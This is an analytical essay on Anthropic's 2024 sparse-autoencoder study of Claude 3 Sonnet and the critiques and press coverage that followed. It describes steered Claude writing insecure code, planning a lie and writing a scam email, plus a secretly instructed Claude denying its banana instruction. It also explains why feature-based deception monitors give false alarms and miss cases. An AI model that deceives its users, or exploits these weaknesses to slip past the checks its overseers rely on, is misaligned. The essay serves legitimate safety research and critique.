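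Turning these features up often had the expected effect. With the security flaw feature at five times its observed maximum, Claude wrote a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a bug that can let data overwrite neighbouring memory. With the secrecy feature at the same setting, Claude planned a lie to the user in its scratchpad, where it could reason before answering. Claude normally refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money, but with the scam feature at ten times its maximum, it wrote one asking for $1,000,000.

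Templeton and colleagues weren't surprised that such features existed. Claude had learned from text full of betrayals, flatterers and killer robots, and a model that predicts such text has to represent what is in it. One of the passages that most strongly activated the feature for treacherous turns was about a company that filled its platform with adverts once it had become dominant. The team pointed out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. Steering shows at most that Claude is capable of lying, not how often it lies when nobody is steering it.

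Even a feature that is active during a conversation can be misleading. When the team asked how to synthesize methamphetamine, Claude's answer began "I cannot". The team estimated that the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general one for harmful content, which responded to text about drugs, credit card theft and violence. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever this feature was active would have flagged this refusal.

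The team also asked Claude about itself, with questions such as "How do you feel?", and excluded any features that were also active on a question about the weather. The most active remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, being trapped, and an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Templeton and colleagues warned that this doesn't mean Claude has malicious goals or is conscious. Claude might, for instance, use the feature for dangerous AI when explaining that its makers trained it to be harmless.

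### What a monitor or a safety test would need

The team thought it was a good sign that features often responded both to discussions of a concept and to examples of it. The security flaw feature, for instance, was active on discussions of security flaws and on code that contained them. An SAE whose training text discusses a danger but contains no examples of it might therefore still have a feature that responds to real examples.

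The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, did not think this was obviously grounds for optimism. One reason for doubt is that a monitor has to distinguish lies from conversations about lying. If a deception feature responds to both, it will be active when a user asks for help with a crime novel.

When a behaviour is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a feature is active on 90% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 answers, a monitor based on that feature would flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. These numbers are invented, but someone would have to measure the actual rates before relying on a deception feature. Templeton and colleagues did not claim to have measured them.

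A monitor could ignore weak activations to reduce false alarms, but this might make it miss real cases. A commenter on *EIS XIII* (2024), a critical post by the researcher Stephen Casper, looked through examples for the feature about AI threatening humanity. Some passages that barely activated it were closely related to the subject, including one with the line "Destroy all technology other than their own". The commenter admitted picking this example by hand, but worried that the features would miss too much to be useful for detecting malicious behaviour. Anthropic's July 2024 test supported this worry, since the three features it tested did not respond to most of the relevant passages.

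The "test set" idea is more ambitious. In machine learning, a test set is a set of examples that developers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned something general. The hope was that features would similarly show whether a model that behaved well in training would still behave well in public use. This would work only if features kept their meaning in situations unlike the SAE's training data.

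The team's main evidence that features might generalize to unfamiliar cases was that many of them responded to images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. The backdoor feature, which responded to text about hidden ways into computer systems, was also active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. This is impressive, but a picture of a hidden camera is a clear example of something hidden. Detecting when a model deceives people in a way nobody has described would be a much harder test.

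An ordinary test set also comes with correct answers. The closest equivalent here would be a model with a known hidden fault, such as a "sleeper agent", which researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then do something harmful. Templeton and colleagues wanted to study next which features activate in a sleeper agent and which activate during jailbreaks. They also wanted to know whether suppressing certain features could provide high assurance that Claude would not help anyone make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2024, both the test set and the removal of dangerous subjects were still research questions. In its later auditing work, Anthropic took up the related problem of finding hidden faults in models.

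Mowshowitz also argued that a monitor based on features could work well in the laboratory but become less reliable once companies relied on it. Nobody had trained Claude 3 Sonnet to make its SAE features look good. If a company started using features to decide which models to keep or how to train them, it might favour models whose bad behaviour did not show up in the features, for example because the behaviour depended on a layer that the SAE did not cover.

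### The word that Claude claimed to forget

The paper's most direct attempt at a safety application was a case study on deception. The researchers told Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had. This was untrue, because a language model cannot delete part of a conversation at a user's request.

The team looked at the features active just before Claude's final answer and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum at that point, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

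A single prompt is enough to show that steering can make an untruthful answer truthful. The example also illustrates an advantage of SAEs over methods that need labelled examples. Someone building a lie detector would probably have collected examples of honesty and dishonesty, and the team said they might not have thought to look for internal conflict.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that features can detect deception. The researchers knew the answer was false before they looked at any features, whereas a monitor would have to work that out from the features. To test detection, they would have needed to predict, from the features alone, which of many answers were true and which were false. The internal conflict feature would probably have done badly. Its strongest activations were on things like torn characters in film dialogue and a writer's mixed feelings about a computer company,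 so it could easily be active on honest answers about difficult choices.

The result is also weak evidence of how reliable the correction is. The same setting might fail on most other false answers, or make Claude "confess" to things that were not true. The result also doesn't show that steering was necessary, since an instruction to be honest might have worked just as well. Two features with quite different meanings had the same effect, so it would be useful to know how many unrelated features would have done the same at similar strengths.

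People also disagreed about whether this was the kind of deception that matters for safety. Mowshowitz at first found it strange to correct Claude for going along with a user's request. He then accepted another commentator's point that the answer was plainly dishonest, but only in the way that playing along with a social fiction is. The deception people worry about most is an AI misleading its developers to achieve its own goals, and correcting a polite pretence may have little in common with catching that.

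### Casper's ten predictions

Casper, then at MIT, had been arguing that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether engineers can use them. On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before the Claude 3 Sonnet study came out, he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. He expected the paper to include some promising demonstrations, but probably no practical use in which SAEs beat existing tools.

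| | What the paper would do | Probability | Casper's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Have people judge whether the inputs that activate features make sense | 99% | Yes |
| 2 | Turn hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
| 5 | Show that running a model through an SAE removes abilities the SAE's training data did not cover | 20% | No |
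| 6 | Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data did cover | 25% | No |
| 7 | Find and fix a new fault that the data did not cover | 5% | No |
| 8 | Use high reconstruction error to detect anomalies such as jailbreaks | 15% | No |
| 9 | Train a model to withstand disruptions to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| 10 | Make arbitrary edits to a model, not ones chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

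Casper credited the paper with the third item because of its experiments on safety-related features. He did not credit it with the sixth because that required SAEs to be competitive with another way of fixing the behaviour, such as screening the training data.

The paper achieved every item that Casper had considered more likely than not, and no others. But he wrote that it "underperformed" his expectations, and calculated a score of −0.74. For an item with probability p, the paper gained 1 − p if it achieved the item and lost p if it didn't. The first three items, which it achieved, earned 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, or 0.26 in total, and the other seven lost a total of 1.

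The score is simply the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities:

3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper's forecasts implied an average of 3.74 successes, and the paper fell short by 0.74. One more success would have raised its score to +0.26, above expectations.

By Casper's own numbers, this result was unsurprising. If the ten items were independent, the paper had about a 33% chance of achieving none of the last seven and about a 25% chance of producing this exact set of three successes and seven failures, which was the most likely combination. The items were probably not independent, because a team that set out to build practical tools might have achieved several of the last seven at once. That makes it more likely that a paper with other aims would achieve none of them.

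The list also mixes different kinds of achievement. Casper noted in advance that items 4 and 5 would not really be interpretability, though they might be good uses of an SAE. Those two items account for 0.40 of the shortfall, but the failure to attempt them is not evidence about whether features help people understand a model.

The score is therefore a poor argument, but the list is a better one. Researchers had already done the first three kinds of task on the list, as Casper had pointed out beforehand. The paper did none of the others, which included most of what someone would want to see before using SAEs to make a model safer, such as fixing a fault that nobody had picked to suit the method.

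Mowshowitz thought Casper was holding the paper to an unreasonable standard, and expected most of the remaining items to happen within a year. A play-money prediction market on Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, was based on a slightly stricter version of that prediction. It required public evidence by 26 May 2025 that researchers had achieved at least eight of the ten on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Three had already happened, so five of the other seven were needed. At one point, traders put the chance at 16%.

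The market resolved No on 2 June 2025. This is only modest evidence that progress was slower than Mowshowitz expected, because just 18 people traded and the market's creator presumed the answer was No after inviting anyone who disagreed to make their case. A No is also compatible with anywhere from none to four of the seven having happened.

### The charge of safety washing

Casper's more serious accusation was about Anthropic's motives. In *EIS XIII*, which he published the day the paper came out, he called its experiments brilliant but wrote that he was beginning to worry that Anthropic's approach was "better explained by safety washing than practical safety work". Safety washing, like greenwashing, means presenting work as more beneficial than it is in order to improve a company's reputation.

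Casper argued that Anthropic kept showing hand-picked examples instead of testing its methods against others, did not submit its interpretability papers to peer review, and promoted each one with posts by the company and its staff. He also thought the new paper should have discussed earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which the examples that activate a unit most strongly suggest a meaning that turns out to be wrong.

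He singled out three sentences from the paper as overselling. The least objectionable was that SAEs had recovered monosemantic features from a one-layer model. The Arabic script feature and others like it support this well. The second, from the list of key results, was "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". This is true if it means some features are interpretable, but a reader could also take it to mean that most are, or that the method works on large models in general. The paper had studied one large model, and its comparison with neurons did not establish how many features had a clear meaning.

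Casper was right about the third sentence, which began "The resulting features are highly abstract" and went on to call them multilingual and multimodal. Elsewhere, the paper says that *many* features are multilingual and multimodal, but the key result leaves out "many". The paper also describes features for the word "alone", for the "be" in "want to be", and for particular positions in a list. Templeton and colleagues looked for features that worked across very different programming languages and found only one concrete example, the feature for errors in code. The abstract of the May 2026 version still calls "the resulting features" multilingual and multimodal without qualification.

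Mowshowitz asked one of the authors about cherry-picking, who assured him it had not happened. He also pointed out that Anthropic had published 3,000 random features, 1,000 from each SAE, which anyone could inspect. This sample is a good answer to the suspicion that only a few features made sense, but it doesn't address the safety claims, because the team had searched for the safety-related features and chosen which experiments to show. Anthropic later described the paper's steering experiments as "qualitative".

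Several people replied that Casper was asking the wrong question about the paper. Before May 2024, nobody had published evidence that SAEs would work on a model as large as Claude 3 Sonnet, and they might well have failed. Mowshowitz said that Anthropic was asking whether the technique worked and what it could do, while Casper was asking whether it beat the alternatives. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed that the point of the paper was to understand SAEs and show that they scale. He thought much of the hype came from people who had never come across steering and assumed that making a chatbot talk constantly about a bridge was a new kind of achievement.

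This is a strong defence of the paper as science, but it does less to justify presenting the paper as a step towards safety. The hopes in Anthropic's announcement depended on SAEs both scaling and being useful, which are separate questions.

A commenter on Casper's post added that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests but not the scaling experiment. That was a good reason for Anthropic to do the scaling experiment first. But outsiders could run the other tests only on models they had access to, so only Anthropic could find out whether features could make Claude safer.

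The same commenter argued that eye-catching results help build excitement about interpretability. They probably do, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence that this made up for the misunderstandings. Another commenter replied that people had systematically overrated this line of work, and that overrating it is especially bad in a field that aims to detect subtle and dangerous failures. A company that wrongly believes it can detect deception inside its models may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

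When someone asked whether the steering experiments counted as practical tasks, Casper gave two reasons why they did not show that SAEs were competitive. The researchers had picked features they already had and shown what those features could do, instead of starting with a list of changes somebody wanted. They also had not compared SAEs with the many other ways of changing a model's behaviour. He admitted a fair comparison would be hard, because an SAE needs a lot of compute at the start and little for each later use, but he thought the paper still needed one.

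His second reason was slightly too strong. In a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues also made a simple steering vector from the same examples they had used to find a feature. They could not interpret any of these vectors from the text that activated them, and in most cases steering with the vectors did not work as expected, even where steering with the feature had. But the vectors were made from only a handful of labelled examples, which put them at a disadvantage, and the team said it did not yet know whether the advantage of SAEs mattered in practice. Later, larger comparisons with linear probes were much less favourable to SAEs.

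The accusation about motives has held up worst. In 2024, Anthropic published two sets of results that made its own features look worse, the July test of missed passages and the October study of steering and social bias. A team that cared mainly about appearances would have had little reason to run or publish those tests. Mowshowitz was also confident that the researchers' main aim was real progress on safety, though he thought Anthropic's messaging as a whole overstated the importance of the results.

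Casper also collaborated with Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long review, published in January 2025, of what the field had yet to solve. Two months later, Anthropic was still presenting its safety applications as early demonstrations. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* described catching Claude inventing an argument to fit a user's incorrect hint as "a proof of concept" for flagging concerning mechanisms.

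In the comments, Casper conceded that Olah and his colleagues had explained well how much remained to be done. But he thought that unqualified statements like those in the key results contributed to false beliefs among the public and in government, including the claim by a group of investors that the black-box problem was solved. He suggested that researchers write defensively, so that their sentences are harder to misuse, while accepting that this takes effort and might not be worth it. In this case it would have taken very little effort, because the key results needed only the word "many", which the team had already used in the introduction.

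## How the press and online commentators described the results

Four large outlets reported on the Claude 3 Sonnet study within days of its release. Kevin Roose covered it for the *New York Times* and Steven Levy for *Wired*. Billy Perrigo's *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* (2024) appeared in *Time*, and Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) came out later that week. All four reports mentioned limits, but some headlines claimed much more than others.

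| | Headline | Bold wording in the text | Limits in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *New York Times* | Black boxes "just got a little less mysterious" | The scariest obstacle no longer seemed like a roadblock (Olah) | Many challenges remain; the largest models probably have billions of features |
| *Wired* | Anthropic had found a way to look inside the black box | "Rosetta Stone" | The researchers denied having solved the problem; an outside expert had reservations |
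| *Time* | "A New Discovery Could Change That" | "a breakthrough toward solving this problem" | Early research; most features missing; a full list too expensive; safety benefits unproven |
| Axios | "map a language model's brain" | Researchers "could directly adjust its dials" | Only "portions" mapped; high cost; each model may need its own catalogue |

### Headlines and articles

The words "a little" made Roose's headline the most cautious of the four. In *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, Mowshowitz called Roose's article reasonably accurate but worried that it made the study look like more progress than it was.

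*Wired* had the widest gap between headline and text. The headline said that Anthropic had found a way to look inside the black box, but Levy reported in the article that when he asked the researchers whether they had solved the black-box problem, their answer was "an instant and unanimous no". The headline is defensible if looking inside means finding something recognisable there, which is much less than understanding how the model works.

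The article's comparison to the Rosetta Stone is more misleading. The stone carries the same decree in three scripts, and scholars could already read one of them, ancient Greek, so they could check their attempts to read the others. Nobody has a parallel text for a language model's activations. Anthropic's researchers wrote that one of the main limitations of their paper was that they had no correct answer to check an SAE against.

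In *Time*, Perrigo put most of the limits in the second-to-last paragraph. They included estimates that training Claude had cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and that finding all its features would take even more computing power than training it. In the last paragraph, Olah said interpretability was no longer cut off from the rest of AI safety research.

Perrigo described features as collections of neurons that researchers could stimulate or suppress, which makes steering sound like switching off one part of a machine. But the same article repeated Anthropic's example of a single neuron that might respond to semicolons, burritos and the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppressing every neuron involved in the bridge feature would therefore also interfere with how the model handles semicolons and burritos. The researchers had moved the activations along one direction, which changes many of them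 at once by different amounts. The simplification began with Anthropic, whose press release, quoted in AIwire's *Anthropic Breaks Open the Black Box* (2024), described every feature as a combination of neurons, much as every word is a combination of letters.

Axios narrowed its headline's claim in the first sentence, which limited the map to "portions" of the model's "mind". It also listed objections under the label "Yes, but", and quoted the paper's statement that nobody knew how many features there were. Its account of steering was less careful. Axios wrote that researchers could adjust the model's dials directly instead of retraining it, and that guardrails might become more reliable as models became easier to program. Five months later, Anthropic found in its own tests on social bias that adjusting one of these dials often had other effects as well.

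### What the reports left out

*Time* and Axios both reported that the list of features was incomplete and that completing it would be extremely expensive. Anthropic had disclosed both limits in its announcement. Neither outlet mentioned that the SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, or that almost two-thirds of the largest SAE's features were dead. Neither asked whether a simpler method could have done the same things.

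A week before the Claude study, *Nature* published a feature by Matthew Hutson, also available as Scientific American's *How Does ChatGPT Think?*. It described how Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues had repeatedly told a language model to lie or to tell the truth, and measured the difference in its activations to get a pattern for truthfulness. They could tell whether the model was being truthful by checking new answers for this pattern, with more than 90% accuracy on a simple task. Adding the pattern to the model's activations made it more honest, and they had used the same procedure to make a model more or less power-seeking, happy, harmless or gender-biased.

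Researchers could already strengthen or weaken concepts in a model, including some that matter for safety, without training an SAE. Perrigo nevertheless wrote that for years the primary way to study a new system's capabilities and risks had been simply to chat with it. Amodei encouraged this view by telling *Time* that the existing approach was like interviewing someone, whereas Anthropic hoped to scan the brain. In Hutson's article, Zou had already compared his own work to a brain scan.

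The Claude study was new in that its SAE produced millions of candidate features without anyone choosing them, while Zou's team had to choose each concept in advance. Zou had also compared studying a one-layer model to studying fruit flies to understand humans, and thought the approach was less suited to explaining sophisticated behaviour. Anthropic partly answered this objection by moving to a commercial model. But the reports spent much of their space on steering, which was less original.

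Hutson's article also exaggerated when it described the 4,096 features in the one-layer study as virtual neurons that each responded "to just one concept". Bricken and colleagues had found that features were much easier to interpret than neurons, but they had graded only a sample and hadn't shown that every feature had a single meaning.

### Whether a feature must be looked for

The outside expert in *Wired* was David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University. He doubted that dictionary learning could give a complete picture of a model's concepts because, by Levy's account, researchers have to be looking for a feature to identify it. Bau had said in Hutson's article that it "really terrifies" him that not even the people building current AI understand what is going on inside it.

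This criticism misdescribes how an SAE learns. Researchers choose the number of features before training, but not what each one responds to, which they find out only afterwards. The criticism fits linear probes and Zou's method much better, because both start from a concept that someone has picked.

Bau's remark makes more sense if it is about what happens after training. The largest SAE had about 11.7 million live features. A person who spent one minute on each, without sleeping, would need about 22 years. Anthropic's researchers therefore searched with prompts on chosen topics. Sometimes they used several prompts and kept only the features that were active on all of them, which helped to exclude features for things like grammar. An automated system can describe far more features than people can, but a person still has to decide which ones to examine closely, so some may go unnoticed.

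Bau was also right that the picture would be incomplete, if only because even the largest SAE had no features for many rarer concepts. Levy may have shortened a longer explanation.

Gizmodo introduced a similar confusion when it summarised Levy's interviews. It reported that working out how to decrypt one feature led the researchers to others, which makes the work sound like breaking a code one symbol at a time. An SAE actually learns all its features in the same training run, and researchers go from one to the next only when finding and interpreting them.

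### How the claims grew in retelling

The bolder wording mostly came from smaller outlets and from articles about other articles. AIwire, a trade publication, had the strongest headline, though its text largely repeated Anthropic's description. VentureBeat used the subheading "Breaking into the black box", but a few sentences later it wrote that Anthropic had made the way AI thinks more intelligible "to at least a very small degree", which would leave readers with the opposite impression.

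VentureBeat also quoted the "first ever detailed look" sentence as coming from the new paper, but it comes from Anthropic's post for the public. The paper was more cautious than the post, so this mistake gave the company's promotional wording more authority than it deserved.

A claim can also grow stronger from one writer to the next even when the hedges survive. Jacob Andreas of MIT told the *New York Times* that understanding how these models work would let people recognise when things were about to go wrong and build better tools for controlling them. GZERO Media quoted this remark to support its own statement that the research "offers hope" that AI companies "will soon have much more control over their creations". GZERO presented this only as a hope, but it added the word "soon", while the remark it quoted gave no date.

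The second case began with the headline in *Time*, which said that a new discovery "could change" the fact that nobody understands AI systems. A month later, ArnoldIT's *Can Anthropic Break Into the AI Black Box?* (2024) summarised Perrigo's article and wrote that "Anthropic may have found the solution". This is also hedged, but it describes a possible solution rather than a step towards one. The blog added that the method would be perfect for congressional hearings if it panned out.

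### Scott Alexander's essay

Online discussion had started seven months earlier, with the one-layer study. In November 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander explained that study to general readers in his Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. He began by saying that people cannot look inside an AI, then wrote "Until now!" and described Anthropic as claiming to have "gazed inside an AI and seen its soul". He was partly joking, and he warned near the top that he might barely understand the subject.

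Alexander's main example was feature 2663, which he said represents God. A sentence from the ancient historian Josephus activated it most strongly, and the other top passages also used the word "God". The neuron that contributed most to the feature had an automatic description about non-English text, so nobody would have found the concept by reading neurons one at a time. When the feature was active, the model was more likely to predict "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla" as the next token.

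The feature named for God also responds to "Godzilla", which shares the letters "God" but has no obvious connection with the concept. The feature therefore seems to represent something closer to the word than to the deity, and its name can mislead. Alexander noticed this and guessed that a more capable model would use separate features for the two. He also reported the study's finding that SAEs with more features split a single feature for "the" in mathematical writing into several, for different branches of mathematics. He took this as a sign of increasing detail, but it is also one reason to doubt that any particular list of features belongs to the model itself.

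Bricken and colleagues had declined to say whether the features were the model's own units. Alexander went further. He described a network in superposition as simulating a larger network, and wrote that, in some sense, an abstract larger AI really was "doing all the cognition". On this view, Anthropic had taken the larger AI apart.

The second half of the essay was much more cautious. Alexander quoted the team's calculation for a layer of 10,000 neurons and an SAE with 100 times as many features. The encoder and decoder would each need a table of 10,000 by 1,000,000 weights, 20 billion in all, and training the SAE might cost more than training the original model. Even with a complete map, someone would have to use it to answer questions such as whether an AI was plotting to kill all humans. With millions of features, that would probably take another AI, which might be plotting too. Alexander's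 account of a striking result in a tiny model and two large problems in extending it was a fair summary of what was known in 2023.

Others were similarly excited that autumn. *Peering Into A.I.'s Black Box*, an episode of The New York Times' technology podcast, promised to describe three ways researchers were "unlocking that black box in hopes of bringing transparency to A.I."

### The post that said "solved"

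Casper had complained about a viral post claiming that interpretability had been solved and models would be safe. Mowshowitz identified it as a thread that a user called Renji the Synthetic Data Maximalist posted on 5 October 2023, the day after Anthropic published the one-layer study. Renji called the study "earth-shattering news", wrote that the "hard problem" of mechanistic interpretability "has been solved", and concluded that safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) was "100% coming".

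Mowshowitz called Renji's conclusion "Obvious Nonsense". At that point, Anthropic had tested the method in detail on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. To guarantee safety, the method would have had to work on much larger models, find nearly all their concepts, explain how those concepts produce behaviour, and let people change that behaviour reliably, and developers would have had to use it. Renji's conclusion assumed all of this, but researchers had not yet shown any of it for a commercial model.

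Casper blamed Anthropic's presentation for claims like this, but Renji's post only partly supports him. Renji had evidently seen other people's caution, and complained that their "formal/cautious/technical language" hid the importance of the result. More caveats in the paper would probably not have persuaded someone who already saw caution as a fault. But Anthropic had just told the public that the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science, which made it easier to mistakenly call the problem "solved". Mowshowitz thought Olah and other researchers were careful in their own comments, but that Anthropic's overall presentation made such conclusions easier to reach.

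### Posts that said "promising"

Most of the posts that Mowshowitz collected in May 2024 were enthusiastic but did not make that mistake. Thomas Wolf, the chief science officer of the AI company Hugging Face, compared reading the paper to analysing an alien life form. Others made predictions. Dylan Field suspected that the work would lead to "important safety breakthroughs", and the researcher known as Davidad expected steering to become as important as system prompts within a few years. The AxBench results count against Davidad's prediction so far, since prompting did far better than steering on the models it tested.

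Simon Willison, linking to the paper by Templeton and colleagues, wrote of "big advances" in interpretability and highlighted the features that represent flattery. Robert Aizi was more critical in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). He thought it was great that the method worked on a production model and especially liked the feature for errors in code, but he worried about naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. Anthropic's test in July showed that this was a real problem, as three of its example features missed most of the relevant passages.

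John Pressman gave one of the better arguments for taking the study seriously, in reply to some critics who had dismissed it as "just steering vectors with extra steps". He argued that someone who builds a steering vector imposes their own concept on the model and learns little about how the model divides the world into concepts. An SAE starts from the model's activations, so if it produces features that people recognise, this is some evidence that the model has learned humanlike concepts. Pressman accepted that nobody yet fully understood how these models work. His argument is reasonable, though the later experiments on models with random weights weaken it.

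Golden Gate Claude may have given more people an impression of control than any article did. Roose, whose report had been fairly restrained, joked that companies could stop making language models because this was the best one. Another user noticed that the steered model misread questions as well as changing the subject, a more useful observation for judging how precise the steering was.

Olah also posted about the results and presented the safety applications as open questions. In Mowshowitz's collection, only Renji, writing seven months earlier, said that researchers had solved interpretability, although a group of investors made a similar claim to governments. Mowshowitz chose these posts because they interested him, so they can't show how common each view was.

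### How coverage stands now

News organisations continued to report breakthroughs on the same problem. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's next major result, a method for tracing how Claude arrives at particular answers, in similar terms. The researchers found that Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation when they could find no evidence of one. Fortune wrote that being able to trace a model's reasoning opened new possibilities for safety audits.

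Three months later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) set out to explain why the most advanced models are a black box "even to the technology's creators". Axios had also written in its 2024 article that the scientists who build these models can't say exactly how they work, but it had put that point below a headline about mapping a model's brain.

*MIT Technology Review* named mechanistic interpretability one of its ten breakthrough technologies of 2026. The magazine began the entry by saying that nobody really understands what language models are or how they work. It then described modest progress in 2025, when researchers gave the public "the best sense yet" of how these models function and started to fit together parts of the puzzle.

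Gideon Lewis-Kraus was less impressed with researchers' progress in *What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either*, published in the *New Yorker* in February 2026. He still used the language of maps, writing of "new cartographers", but said that language models are black boxes and that "we don't really understand how they work".

Lewis-Kraus, who had spent months reporting on Anthropic, described one of its experiments in Fresh Air's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026). Joshua Batson of the interpretability team secretly instructed Claude to bring every conversation round to bananas and never to admit it. Asked about quantum mechanics, Claude compared it to a banana whose ripeness nobody can know until they open it, then denied knowing where the banana had come from. Batson suggested that the model might be lying, but said there were other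 interpretations, and used an internal tool to look at Claude's associations. *Time* had reported in 2024 that researchers could find and suppress features for manipulation, but in this experiment Batson still had to work out whether Claude was lying, even though he had written the secret instruction himself.

The *New York Times Magazine* returned to the subject in 2026 with Oliver Whang's article "We Don't Really Know How A.I. Works. That's a Problem". Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Whang's comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue evaluated billions of positions, but its designers had written its rules, so there was "no mystery around what was going on inside". People can ask a modern language model for an explanation, as they would ask a doctor why they need antidepressants, but in an extract published by beSpacific, Whang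 argues that such explanations are not good enough for most medical purposes. Whang writes that researchers "might need to learn how to open the black box of its brain", whereas a podcast from the same newspaper had described them in 2023 as already unlocking it.

The newer headlines, such as "We don't know how AI works", can also mislead. That statement is true of a model as a whole, but a reader could take it to mean that researchers know nothing about what happens inside one, which was already false in 2024.

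Alexander changed his mind more explicitly than any news organisation did. In a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, he recalled that "spirits were high" after the 2023 study, but that by 2024 and 2025 everyone was "confused and miserable" again. As before, his example was a feature for God, which on closer inspection might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. He called SAEs "muddled and subjective", but still good enough for some everyday work.

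## The statement to governments that the black-box problem was resolved

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told the US and British governments that researchers had solved the black-box problem.

The claim first appeared in an open letter to President Biden on 3 November 2023, four days after he signed an executive order on AI. The signatories were prominent academics, venture capital executives and heads of AI startups who feared that the order would stifle development, according to *The Stifling Potential of Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2024). They included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta. The signatories acknowledged that advocates of safety guidelines often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but wrote that "recent advancements in the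 AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models".

Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim to a US Senate forum on 6 December. He wrote in the *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that the AI industry's recent advances "have now solved this problem". The firm also made the claim to a House of Lords committee studying large language models. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* looks like a hasty adaptation of an American text. It refers to the West's dynamic with China where Casado's statement has "our dynamic with China", but the same sentence still calls "America's AI leadership" crucial.

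### Why the argument needed the claim

Casado was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI. His first argument was that anyone can read open-source code, so a huge number of people can look for security flaws that might stay hidden in a closed product. This is reasonable for ordinary software. If a program reserves one byte too few for a piece of text, a reader can point to the faulty line and correct it.

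An open model is harder to check. Its developer publishes the weights, which are billions of numbers produced by training, and a fault can't be found in any single line of them. Having more people inspect the weights is much less useful if none of them can tell what the numbers mean. The black-box problem, which Casado dismissed in half a sentence, was therefore a direct objection to his security argument.

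An example from about a year later shows how much work it took to find a single fault. It appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI. Language models at the time often answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9, and defended the answer when asked to explain it. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which text most strongly activated each unit of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, and had used another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model which number was bigger, some of the most active units had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. The researchers suppressed the units for dates and Bible verses, and the model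 gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky praised the demonstration but pointed out that fixing the same fault in a five-line Python program would have been trivial. The letter's signatories had treated a model and a program as much the same thing.

They could have made a better argument for open models, which is that outsiders can examine them. Transluce could examine Llama because Meta had published its weights, but outsiders could not examine Claude in the same way. Casado's third argument, that academics need open models for their research, is similar. But it is most persuasive if researchers still have much to learn about how models work, which he denied in his first argument.

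### Whether the claim was about sparse autoencoders

These documents don't link the claim to sparse autoencoders. The sentence doesn't name a method, a laboratory or a paper. Casado's statement to the Senate cites no research, although he began it by complaining that people who warn of doom often offer "minimal or no data" for their claims.

The timing is the best reason to suspect a link. Anthropic published its one-layer study 30 days before the letter and said the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science. The viral post that called the problem "solved" appeared a day after the study. Someone drafting the letter that October could easily have seen either, and "recent advancements in the AI sector" would be a natural way to refer to them.

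It could also naturally refer to many other things. Casado wrote that critics say models' conclusions are not "explainable". Researchers also use that word for older methods unrelated to SAEs, such as estimating which parts of an input most affected the output. He might have had one of those in mind, or nothing specific.

The date of the British evidence is uncertain, so it doesn't settle the matter either. The committee's call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, so anything the firm sent on time would have predated Anthropic's study. But *If Anyone Builds It* places the firm's evidence after the Biden letter.

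If the signatories meant SAEs, the research did not support their claim. Anthropic's study covered only one very small model. The letter also described the black-box problem as models' lack of transparency about the "logic behind their conclusions". Resolving that would have required explaining how a model gets from its input to its answer, which is harder than showing that some features have recognisable meanings. Bricken and colleagues had presented their features as a starting point for that work.

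### Admissions without a correction

One early objection came from Scott Alexander, who had been excited about the one-layer study. In a February 2024 post excerpted in Scene Wiki's *A16Z*, he wrote that no AI researcher would support the firm's claim, "despite some recent promising first steps". He concluded that the firm either did not understand the basics of a field it was investing in or was committing perjury.

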